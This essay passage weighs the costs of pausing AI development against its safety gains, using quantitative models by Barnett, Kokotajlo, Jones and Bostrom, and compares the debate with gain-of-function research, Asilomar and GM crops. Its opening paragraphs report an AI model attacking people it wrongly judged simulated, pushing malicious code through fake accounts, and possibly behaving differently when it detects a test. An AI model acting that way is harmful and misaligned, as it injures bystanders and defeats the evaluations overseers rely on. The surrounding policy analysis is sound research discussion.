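Learning from an accident also depends on understanding why it happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The full report includes 100 scenarios that measure whether a model will attack people unconnected with its task.

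Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training improved them or they had become more aware of being tested. If training is responsible, people found a fault and corrected it, as they would with an ordinary product. If awareness is responsible, the results are more reassuring but may be less reliable than before.

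In the waiting example, suppose waiting always ends in a test that passes every safe system but also passes a dangerous one with probability f. If people build whatever passes, waiting is worth 85 − 100f when the loss is 1,000. A test that misses half of the dangerous systems still leaves waiting worth 35, much better than never building. But if the loss is 10,000, waiting is worth 85 − 1,000f, so it is better than never building only if the test misses less than 8.5% of dangerous systems. The worse the possible disaster, the more reliable the test has to be, but tests are less reliable on models that can detect them.

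Time also limits trial and error. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human, doubles about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, so the figure doesn't directly measure danger. AISI took nearly three months to go from its first alert to its October analysis of why the incident happened, which is most of one doubling at that rate. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, enough time for about two doublings, or roughly a fourfold increase.

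AI progress may be speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. He concludes that "we are running out of time". Investigators can use AI too, and they can leave some failures unexplained when the next model appears, as long as they find the serious ones before a model can cause an irreversible one. They have managed this so far, but the 2026 incidents give at least as much reason to slow down as to relax.

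### Rules that nobody can undo

A pause can also cause irreversible harm, since a safe AI might have saved people who die during the delay. A rule can also remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. The 1962 drug law is still in force, and the NRC took decades to propose dropping the ALARA radiation standard. In both cases, an agency and the companies it regulated had built their practices around the rule. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that a ban on AI also has to work on the first try, since a badly designed ban might fail and leave no chance to design another.

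In the same arithmetic, with a loss of 500, building now is worth 40, and waiting is worth 60 if it has an even chance of revealing whether AI is safe. But if the chance that the pause never ends, even after people learn that AI is safe, exceeds about 31%, building now is better. With a loss of 1,000, building now is never the best choice, but a pause that is likely to become permanent is worth little more than a ban.

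A defender of the pause can answer that extinction is irreversible, whereas Congress can repeal a bad law. If the risk is large enough, this difference probably justifies the pause. The argument is weaker if enforcing the pause gives a government powers that it never surrenders, because permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids some of this in theory, since the regulator adjusts it whenever the evidence changes and always has a reason to keep to it. But they assume a regulator that wants what is best for society. A regulator with the FDA's incentives would find it much easier to lower the limit than to raise it.

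## What delaying AI would cost

Critics of the FDA count the patients who die while the agency reviews a good drug. Advanced AI might find many good drugs, and until it does, people will go on dying of cancer, heart disease and old age. Anyone who thinks that delaying one drug for two years can kill thousands should also consider whether delaying AI for that long would kill millions.

### The 0.7% bar

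In April 2024, Matthew Barnett and the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo worked out how much a pause would have to improve safety to be worthwhile, in the discussion below Tabarrok's essay on AI regulation. Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher for MIRI) is averse to very strong controls on AI, while Kokotajlo would welcome a pause.

About 0.7% of the world's people, or roughly 56 million, die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of 0.7% of everyone alive, whereas extinction would kill everyone. For people now alive, then, the pause is worth it only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the threshold for someone who mostly wants to help present humans.

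Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed about what a pause would achieve. Kokotajlo meant a pause beginning when companies are about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He guessed that a one-year pause would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points, about 14 times the 0.7-point bar. He thought a gain that large would justify the pause even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett put the whole risk at not much above 10%, so he didn't see how any policy could cut it by ten points. He found it plausible that a pause could cut it by 0.7 points, but he was sceptical of the explanations people had given of how it would help. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett's 10% included futures in which nobody builds AGI, so his estimate of the danger if somebody does build it should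 be higher.

If the risk from AI is 10%, a one-year pause has to remove about a fourteenth of it to save as many lives as the delay loses. At 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate, it has to remove about a seventh. Both are reductions of about 0.7 percentage points. On the superforecasters' estimate, the whole risk is only 0.38%, so even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would lose more lives than it saved. The required reduction is smaller when the risk is higher, because these lives are lost to delay only if AI would have gone well. At a 50% risk, it is about 0.35 points.

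Long pauses are much harder to justify if only people now alive count and AI really would stop them dying. On those assumptions, even if a treaty completely removed a 10% risk of extinction, after about fifteen years the deaths during the delay would outweigh the lives saved. MIRI's treaty might last for decades, so the 10% chance of extinction that MIRI cites isn't enough to justify it.

### Changing the assumptions

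The bar depends on what AI would do for medicine and on whose lives count:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that a one-year pause needs |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 0.7 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| Count life-years; AI cures diseases but people still age | about 0.18 points |
| Count life-years; AI lets everyone live for many centuries | about 0.7 points |
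| Ten future generations, each as large as today's population, also count | about 0.06 points |
| AI that escapes control kills half of humanity | 1.4 points, in the risk of losing control |

Counting life-years lowers the bar because most people who die in a given year are old. The 0.18 figure is based on the assumptions that each of them loses ten years and that the average person would lose forty in an extinction. But if AI could make old people young again, an 85-year-old who died during the pause would lose as many centuries of life as a child would, and the bar would go back up.

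Slow clinical trials don't reduce the harm of delaying AI the way a smaller medical benefit would. If AI's cures would take ten years to reach patients, a one-year pause makes them take eleven, and the patients they would have saved in that extra year still die. A pause that exempts medical AI would do less harm, but the narrow systems that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow might find fewer cures than a superintelligence would.

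The answer depends most on whether future generations are counted. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Barnett doesn't accept that weighting. He cares a good deal about his family and friends and has no strong urge to sacrifice them for a slightly better chance that the species survives. He also thinks that AIs that escaped human control would probably have moral value. If so, the future could still have value after human extinction, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay by less.

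### Growth against extinction

Besides lengthening lives, AI could make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for that wealth. In his models, the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

In his first model, using AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. People should keep using AI until that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. How long that takes depends on γ, a parameter for how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The multiple then rises so slowly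 that people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If each year of use carries a 2% risk, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

γ matters so much because it determines how much extra consumption can improve a life. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, Jones's formula for the wellbeing in a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. An average American is at 6. Infinite wealth would raise that only to 7, and a gain of one sixth doesn't justify a large risk of death.

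His second model makes the risk a single gamble and lets AI reduce the death rate as well. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes much larger risks acceptable because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. Jones assumes a death rate of 1% a year without AI and discounts the future by another 1% a year, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. If AI halved the death rate, the future would be worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk.

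In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it above 90% if AI does, because all the later generations would live longer too. This result is a poor argument against a pause, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people can wait, later generations could have the long lives and a smaller risk of never being born. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause was worthwhile under certain assumptions.

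Society can also reduce the risk by funding safety research. In most of the scenarios in Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), it makes sense to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Safety research needn't delay anyone's cure, so it should come before a pause wherever the two would reduce the risk equally.

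### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom returned to the question of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this time counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building superintelligence is also dangerous.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it gives people more years on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the risk must be below 33%.

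Waiting is a third option if research makes AI safer in the meantime. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
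| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People wait longest when research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because fast progress soon finishes the job and without any progress they have no reason to wait. Bostrom also tries discounting the future by 3% a year, so that distant centuries of life count for less. With a yearly fall of 10%, the wait in the 20% column then rises from about eight months to 2.6 years.

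These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate. For people to live another 40 years on average, that rate has to be 2.5% a year, more than three times the real figure. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die in the first few years of a delay than the model implies. A rate of 1% is more realistic for the next decade, since it allows for today's population growing older. With that rate, his formula gives a wait of about eight and a half years instead of eight months. At a starting risk of 5% and the same yearly progress, the best choice is still not to wait.

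Under the model, gambles that many people would find appalling can also be worth taking. In a version with discounting, diminishing returns and a better quality of life afterwards, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is worth taking once it reaches about 21%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though at 58 he has more to gain from early cures than most people do. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world's survival. The reply was that the calculation could still be one part of a fuller moral view. Neither this calculation alone nor one that ignores the people who would die waiting can settle the matter.

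Those people also have conflicting interests. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting for safer AI, but a patient with a 10% chance of dying this year benefits from a one-year pause only if it cuts the risk of dying from AI by about ten percentage points. Bostrom therefore thinks giving priority to the worst off, many of whom are ill or old, would favour going faster.

### When a pause is worth most

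Barnett thinks an early pause would help alignment research very little. Progress in that research depends on how many talented people do it and how good the models they can test are, so an extra year helps much more at some times than at others. If governments had halted computer chip production for a year in 2003, he argues, AI would have come a year later and alignment researchers would have learned almost nothing more. He thinks the same is true of 2013 and probably of 2018.

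He particularly dislikes a ban on starting large training runs, because it keeps better models from safety researchers while algorithms keep improving. Companies could then make a sudden jump in capabilities when the ban ends. He is more open to delaying the release of a finished model until it has passed safety tests, and he expected to favor delay more as AI advanced. By that reasoning, a pause would be more useful at the end of 2026 than it would have been in 2018, since researchers now have much more capable models to study.

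Kokotajlo guesses that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Suppose the first year cuts the risk by ten points and the next nine years cut it by another ten. At 0.7 points a year, the harm from those nine years of delay is equivalent to 6.3 points of risk, so they are worthwhile too. But if the first year cuts the risk by one point and the next nine by one more, the first year is still worthwhile, while the other nine do far more harm than good. People who agree on when to pause can therefore still disagree on how long the pause should last.

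Bostrom also expects a late pause to work best, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. On those figures, a one-year pause removes 43% of the risk and a ten-year pause about 62%, so the first year brings more than two thirds of the benefit of a ten-year pause. He made these rates up to illustrate the idea, and Kokotajlo was guessing as well, so their agreement isn't much evidence. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before using it widely.

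Yudkowsky and Soares would object that Bostrom's late pause may not come in time. In his scenario, a developer has a finished system that could kill everyone and must keep it contained while researchers study it. AISI had trouble containing much weaker models in July 2026. A government that waits for the perfect moment must also recognise it and have some way of stopping companies when it arrives. Both problems are reasons to build something like MIRI's Off Switch early, which would delay hardly any cures.

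### Counting the deaths

A critic of the FDA can favour delaying AI, but they should be willing to say how many deaths the delay could cause. If they want a two-year pause and expect AI to end most disease, they are accepting something like 110 million deaths to reduce the chance of 8 billion. They might still be right to want the pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint, but argues that its advocates should admit that the trade-offs can weigh against restraint even while AI still poses a serious risk.

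The same critic could say, much as Gorski did about the lung cancer drug, that nobody has shown AI will cure ageing. This is a fair reason to lower the estimate of deaths from delay. But the claim that AI will kill everyone is also unproven, so anyone who accepts informed guesses about extinction has to accept them about medicine too.

A government that pauses AI could also loosen drug approval rules, so that the cures researchers can already find with existing models reach patients sooner. If faster approval saves as many lives as the FDA's critics believe, this could offset some of the harm of the delay.

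## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some people who want faster cures also want governments to stop part of the research that might produce them. Gain-of-function research, in the sense used in this debate, means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines against them. If an altered virus escaped, it could kill people around the world who had nothing to do with the research. Anyone who wants to restrict AI because companies are risking other people's lives should want to restrict these experiments too.

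### Who wants both

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022), Soares calls gain-of-function research "recklessly foolish" and complains in the same paragraph that more useful work, such as removing needless bureaucracy around vaccines, is languishing. He wants the government to stop the research and to interfere less with vaccines.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that he wanted more progress nearly everywhere, but he named gain-of-function research and chemical weapons among the few things that might deserve restraint. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and moves in the same circles, says in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025) that if the choice were between going further and standing still, he would push forward on everything except a very small list of things, such as gain-of-function research, weapons and superintelligent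 AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, has said he is puzzled that gain-of-function research hasn't slowed since COVID-19.

These are only a few people, and others in the same communities are more cautious. A commenter on *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* warns effective altruists against talking as if biosecurity were simple and saying they would "just ban all GOF" (gain-of-function research). A LessWrong commenter on *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* vaguely remembers that the leading biosecurity people saw easier ways to make progress.

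That commenter is interested in a ban largely as practice for banning dangerous AI. Someone who supported a ban only for that reason would not show that they apply their principle beyond AI. Soares also sees a ban as practice, but he clearly thinks the research is dangerous in itself.

### How many deaths to expect

The modern dispute began in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how American officials summoned the virologist Michael Imperiale to Maryland in early 2012 and handed him drafts of two papers, one of which a foreign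 government considered too risky to post or email. The officials had funded the work and called it vital for pandemic preparation, but some scientists feared that it could start a pandemic.

In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated how many deaths to expect from each year that one laboratory does such work:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
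|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that this infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Deaths if there is a pandemic | about 20 million | about 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The infection rate came from American records, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at the second-highest level of containment. The chance of spread came from outbreak models. The range of estimated deaths depends mostly on how lethal the virus is. If a third of the world caught it, a fatality rate of 1% would kill a little over 20 million people and a rate of 60% would kill about 1.4 billion.

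Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory was far safer than those records implied. It had extra containment, experienced staff, vaccines, antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each safeguard and concluded that the work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

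The estimates differ mainly in the assumed chance that a worker catches the virus and passes it on. Lipsitch and Inglesby based that chance on what had happened across many laboratories, while Fouchier based it on what should happen in a single laboratory with his safeguards. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities together makes sense only if they fail independently. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drugs or go into quarantine, so one mistake can defeat several safeguards.

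Even a small chance that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong matters more than his figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance that his laboratory is no safer than the others implies an expected toll of at least 2 deaths a year on the low estimate and 1,400 on the high one, so ignoring it would require extraordinary confidence in the safeguards.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation has weaknesses too. It assumes that the altered virus would spread among people as it does among ferrets, and it leaves out the research's benefits. If a natural pandemic would kill 20 million people and the research cut that toll by just 1%, it would save 200,000 lives, which equals the deaths expected from 100 laboratory-years under the low estimate. But it's hard to show that the research would have this benefit. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, who dismisses the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, still wants to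 stop the research because it did nothing to help in an actual pandemic.

### American policy since 2014

The US government's first policy on such research, in 2012, covered experiments on a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. Its main steps since then have been:

| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily |
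| 2017 | Review framework | Replaced the pause with an extra review of proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Wider oversight policy | Told universities and funders to screen more pathogens and experiments, starting in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and suspended it elsewhere |
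| July 2026 | Funding ban | Prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and set up an independent review of borderline projects |

President Trump signed the executive order the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal money from supporting seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen, if they could have serious consequences for society. Researchers must say in writing whether their work might be covered. A single government-wide board will review doubtful cases, normally within 90 days. Researchers or universities that break the rules could lose their current federal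 funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the board and until mid-November to issue guidance to universities. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place. In August, the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, also proposed broader biosafety rules that would cover all biohazards while cutting red tape for low-risk work (NIH 2026), and it took comments until 19 October. The proposal broadly resembles the position Soares and Mowshowitz take, though it is much less strict.

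### How the controls worked

For most of this period the definitions were narrow and there were many ways around them. After the 2014 pause, NIH let about half of the affected projects resume. Ralph Baric, a prominent coronavirus researcher, feared that the pause would end his work, but NIH let him continue. The 2017 framework applied only if a pathogen was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. NIH chose which of its own proposals to send for the extra review and sent only a handful.

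NIH had to identify the dangers in research it wanted to fund. An unnamed NIH official told *Vanity Fair* that since the moratorium on gain-of-function research, everyone had "gone wink-wink" and done it anyway, according to Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021). The official also said that banning such research would mean banning all of virology.

People disagreed about which experiments counted as gain-of-function research. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, of funding such research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied that the term applied to the work. ASBMB's *Gain of function research* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Evans as saying that "no one agrees on what it is", and says there is no evidence that NIH-funded research started the pandemic.

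The 2026 policy has the opposite problem, because its definition of a biological agent covers any microbe that can harm a person, animal or plant, or even spoil food. Its reach therefore depends almost entirely on what officials consider a serious consequence. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

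The ban also applies only to federal money. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded projects of this kind every year, but the policy only "strongly encourage[s]" laboratories with no federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Stopping their work would require further action, probably by Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

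Other governments can also allow research that the United States won't fund. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of this research, notes in *Caring, the problem within* that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed the United States.

### Trying the easier case first

Early in 2021 Soares began advising effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He told them that if they couldn't get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, they wouldn't manage it in the much harder case of AI. Few people profit from gain-of-function research and governments pay for much of it, whereas AI companies stand to make enormous sums. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is also more abstract. By October 2022 he judged that effective altruists had achieved "approximately nothing". John Wentworth, an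 AI alignment researcher, asked that year why governments would jointly stop dangerous AI if they wouldn't even ban gain-of-function research.

Kokotajlo replied that he had heard only one viable counterargument, which is that governments are so big and varied that they can be competent at a harder task while failing at an easier one. He suggested this might leave a 10% chance of sensible action on AI. Another reply was that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though many countries had much stronger reasons to want those than to want flu experiments. However, the superpowers had the motive and the leverage to hold smaller countries back.

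A commenter recalled that the futurist Anders Sandberg studied past bans and found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, such as chemical weapons and human cloning. If that's right, it supports Soares, since companies and governments want AI very much. But pathogen research may not be as easy to restrict as it looks, because NIH is an old and powerful agency with its own programme to defend. AI had no equivalent agency in 2022.

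One commenter thought effective altruists should try to get gain-of-function research banned, partly for the practice. The commenter pointed out that California's YIMBYs, who want the state to allow more housing, were much worse at dealing with legislators and the press when they started, but later won major changes.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* rejects the comparison for another reason. It argues that American laboratories escaped tough rules after COVID-19 because the virus did not come from them, but that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame millions of deaths on a big technology company. The virus's origin is still disputed. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that most scientists still think it came from animals, while several American agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory leak with low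 or moderate confidence. The argument is plausible for a disaster that people survive and can trace to a company, but Yudkowsky worries that the first serious AI disaster will leave nobody alive to react.

Soares's "approximately nothing" is out of date now that the United States has stopped funding the research. This is some evidence against his pessimism, but less than it might seem, because the change took 13 years by Wain-Hobson's count and came from a president whom few people in the debate had expected to act. It is also only one country's funding ban, and Soares had a worldwide ban in mind. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, governments would have to move much faster and cover private companies from the start.

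### What the comparison supports

The comparison gives some support to the claim that making an exception for AI is not special pleading. Soares and Mowshowitz want to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which has nothing to do with computers, because it could kill huge numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. Soares also wants less bureaucracy for vaccines, which come from the same field. Both writers are applying a principle that extends beyond AI, even if they learned to care about it through AI.

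People can support a gain-of-function ban without making an exception to their usual case against regulation. At $10 million a life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate implies an expected harm of $20 billion for each year that one laboratory does this research. The research has little commercial value and only a few laboratories do the most dangerous kind, so little would be lost by stopping it unless it would have helped to prevent a pandemic. A critic of the FDA could support a ban using the same sort of arithmetic they use against drug delays. A long halt to AI needs a much stronger argument, because millions of people could die for lack of cures that AI would have helped to find.

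The evidence is also better for pathogens. Flu pandemics have happened, and laboratories have records of past infections, so Lipsitch and Inglesby could make an estimate. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence. Their worst case would also leave about four fifths of humanity alive, so anyone who says AI is special because it could kill everyone needs a different reason to ban these experiments. If that reason is that killing a billion bystanders is bad enough, they can't limit the exception to technologies that could cause extinction.

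Mirror life is a closer match. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, and in theory they could threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating them, called for the research to stop unless someone could show it was safe. The July 2026 policy bars federal funding for it. No government has passed a law against it, and some scientists oppose a ban at this stage. As with superintelligence, the case for stopping depends on a theory about something nobody can safely test. But no industry depends on mirror life yet, so it is far easier to give up.

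## Whether the argument proves too much

Scientists wanted to stop other technologies before mirror life because of dangers nobody had seen. Opponents of many earlier technologies also said that the one they opposed was an exception because learning from mistakes would be too dangerous. This version of the special pleading charge is the hardest to answer. If the reasons for restricting AI would also have justified banning technologies that turned out to be safe and useful, they are bad reasons, however consistently people apply them.

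Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, estimates that fears about AI safety have taken over public discussion at least once a year since 2023, in familiar terms. This repetition is little evidence against the warnings, because a danger can be real and growing even if it hasn't yet caused harm. Lists of past false alarms don't settle much either, because people have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. It's more useful to ask whether the same reasoning would have led to a ban in a few cases that resemble AI.

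### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wondered whether the virus's DNA would copy itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because one of these tumour viruses might cause cancer in people.

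In July 1974 Berg and other American scientists asked their colleagues to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the second as combining such self-copying DNA with DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses. Many biologists were dismayed, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

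About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and voted to resume work under strict rules. Only four or five opposed the final statement, among them James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the conference's two principles, that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and make it as strong as the estimated risk requires. For the riskier experiments this meant secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

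Regulators didn't relax the rules substantially until the end of 1978. Distillations quotes Watson calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". He told Web of Stories that most of the work was delayed by two years, and work on cancer viruses by four.

None of the feared dangers appeared. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" without any documented hazard to public health, and most such work was no longer regulated. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears "greatly overstated" but still consider Asilomar a success, because scientists could loosen the rules as they learned more.

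Someone who used the AI argument in 1974 would certainly have supported the moratorium, because the harm might have spread to people who had never agreed to it and nobody knew how likely the harm was. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale arguing against delay at an earlier Asilomar meeting. He warned that precautions would slow the effort to control cancer and said that scientists ought to accept some risk. But a wait of two to four years was a small sacrifice for people who couldn't rule out a cancer epidemic. Fredrickson asks critics to judge the conference by what its members knew at the time, which means ignoring the later benefits and the fact that the feared hazards never appeared.

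Whether the same reasoning would have led to a permanent ban depends on whether biologists could learn anything safely. According to Fredrickson, they needed the experiments they feared in order to find out whether the fear was justified. Containment solved this problem by letting them study a weakened bacterium in a sealed room. Bacteria don't change their behavior because they recognize a test, but some of AISI's results suggest that AI models might. This is probably the best reason to think that a pause on AI would be harder to end than the one in 1974.

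People who fear AI have studied the Asilomar conference as a model, while their opponents cite it as a false alarm. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 67-page study in which the researcher Katja Grace examined whether the scientists had acted early and successfully, and what AI researchers could learn from them. Both descriptions of Asilomar are fair, since a precaution can be reasonable even when the danger turns out not to exist.

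### Modified crops and the ruin argument

Farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. Opponents feared that the crops would put new toxins and allergens into food, or that their genes would spread to wild plants. American agencies reviewed the crops under existing laws, and American farmers planted them widely. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few.

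The most rigorous argument for a ban is in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors. They distinguish local harm from ruin, which spreads everywhere and can't be undone. Anyone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will probably be ruined eventually. If each risk has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after n risks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, that is 63% after 1,000 risks and over 99% after 5,000. Benefits along the way can't make up for ruin, so Taleb and his co-authors would stop any activity that might cause it until its supporters had shown it to be safe.

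They applied this rule to modified crops but not to nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident is local, while one modified variety can cover much of the planet and its genes may spread. They argued that traditional breeders changed plants slowly and locally, so their mistakes stayed small.

Critics can accept the formula but reject its use here, because it gives a near-certain chance of ruin only if the risk from each crop stays above some minimum as experience grows. If the first crop carried a risk of 0.1% and each later one carried 10% less risk than the one before, the total risk could never exceed 1%, however many crops farmers planted. Also, no one has described a convincing way for modified maize to ruin the world.

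Traditional breeding also looks riskier than Taleb's comparison allows. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation to produce random mutations. Berg and Singer complained that regulators were stricter with plants that had precise, known genetic changes than with traditionally bred plants, which probably contained unknown ones. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the hybrids, all conventionally bred, shared a weakness.

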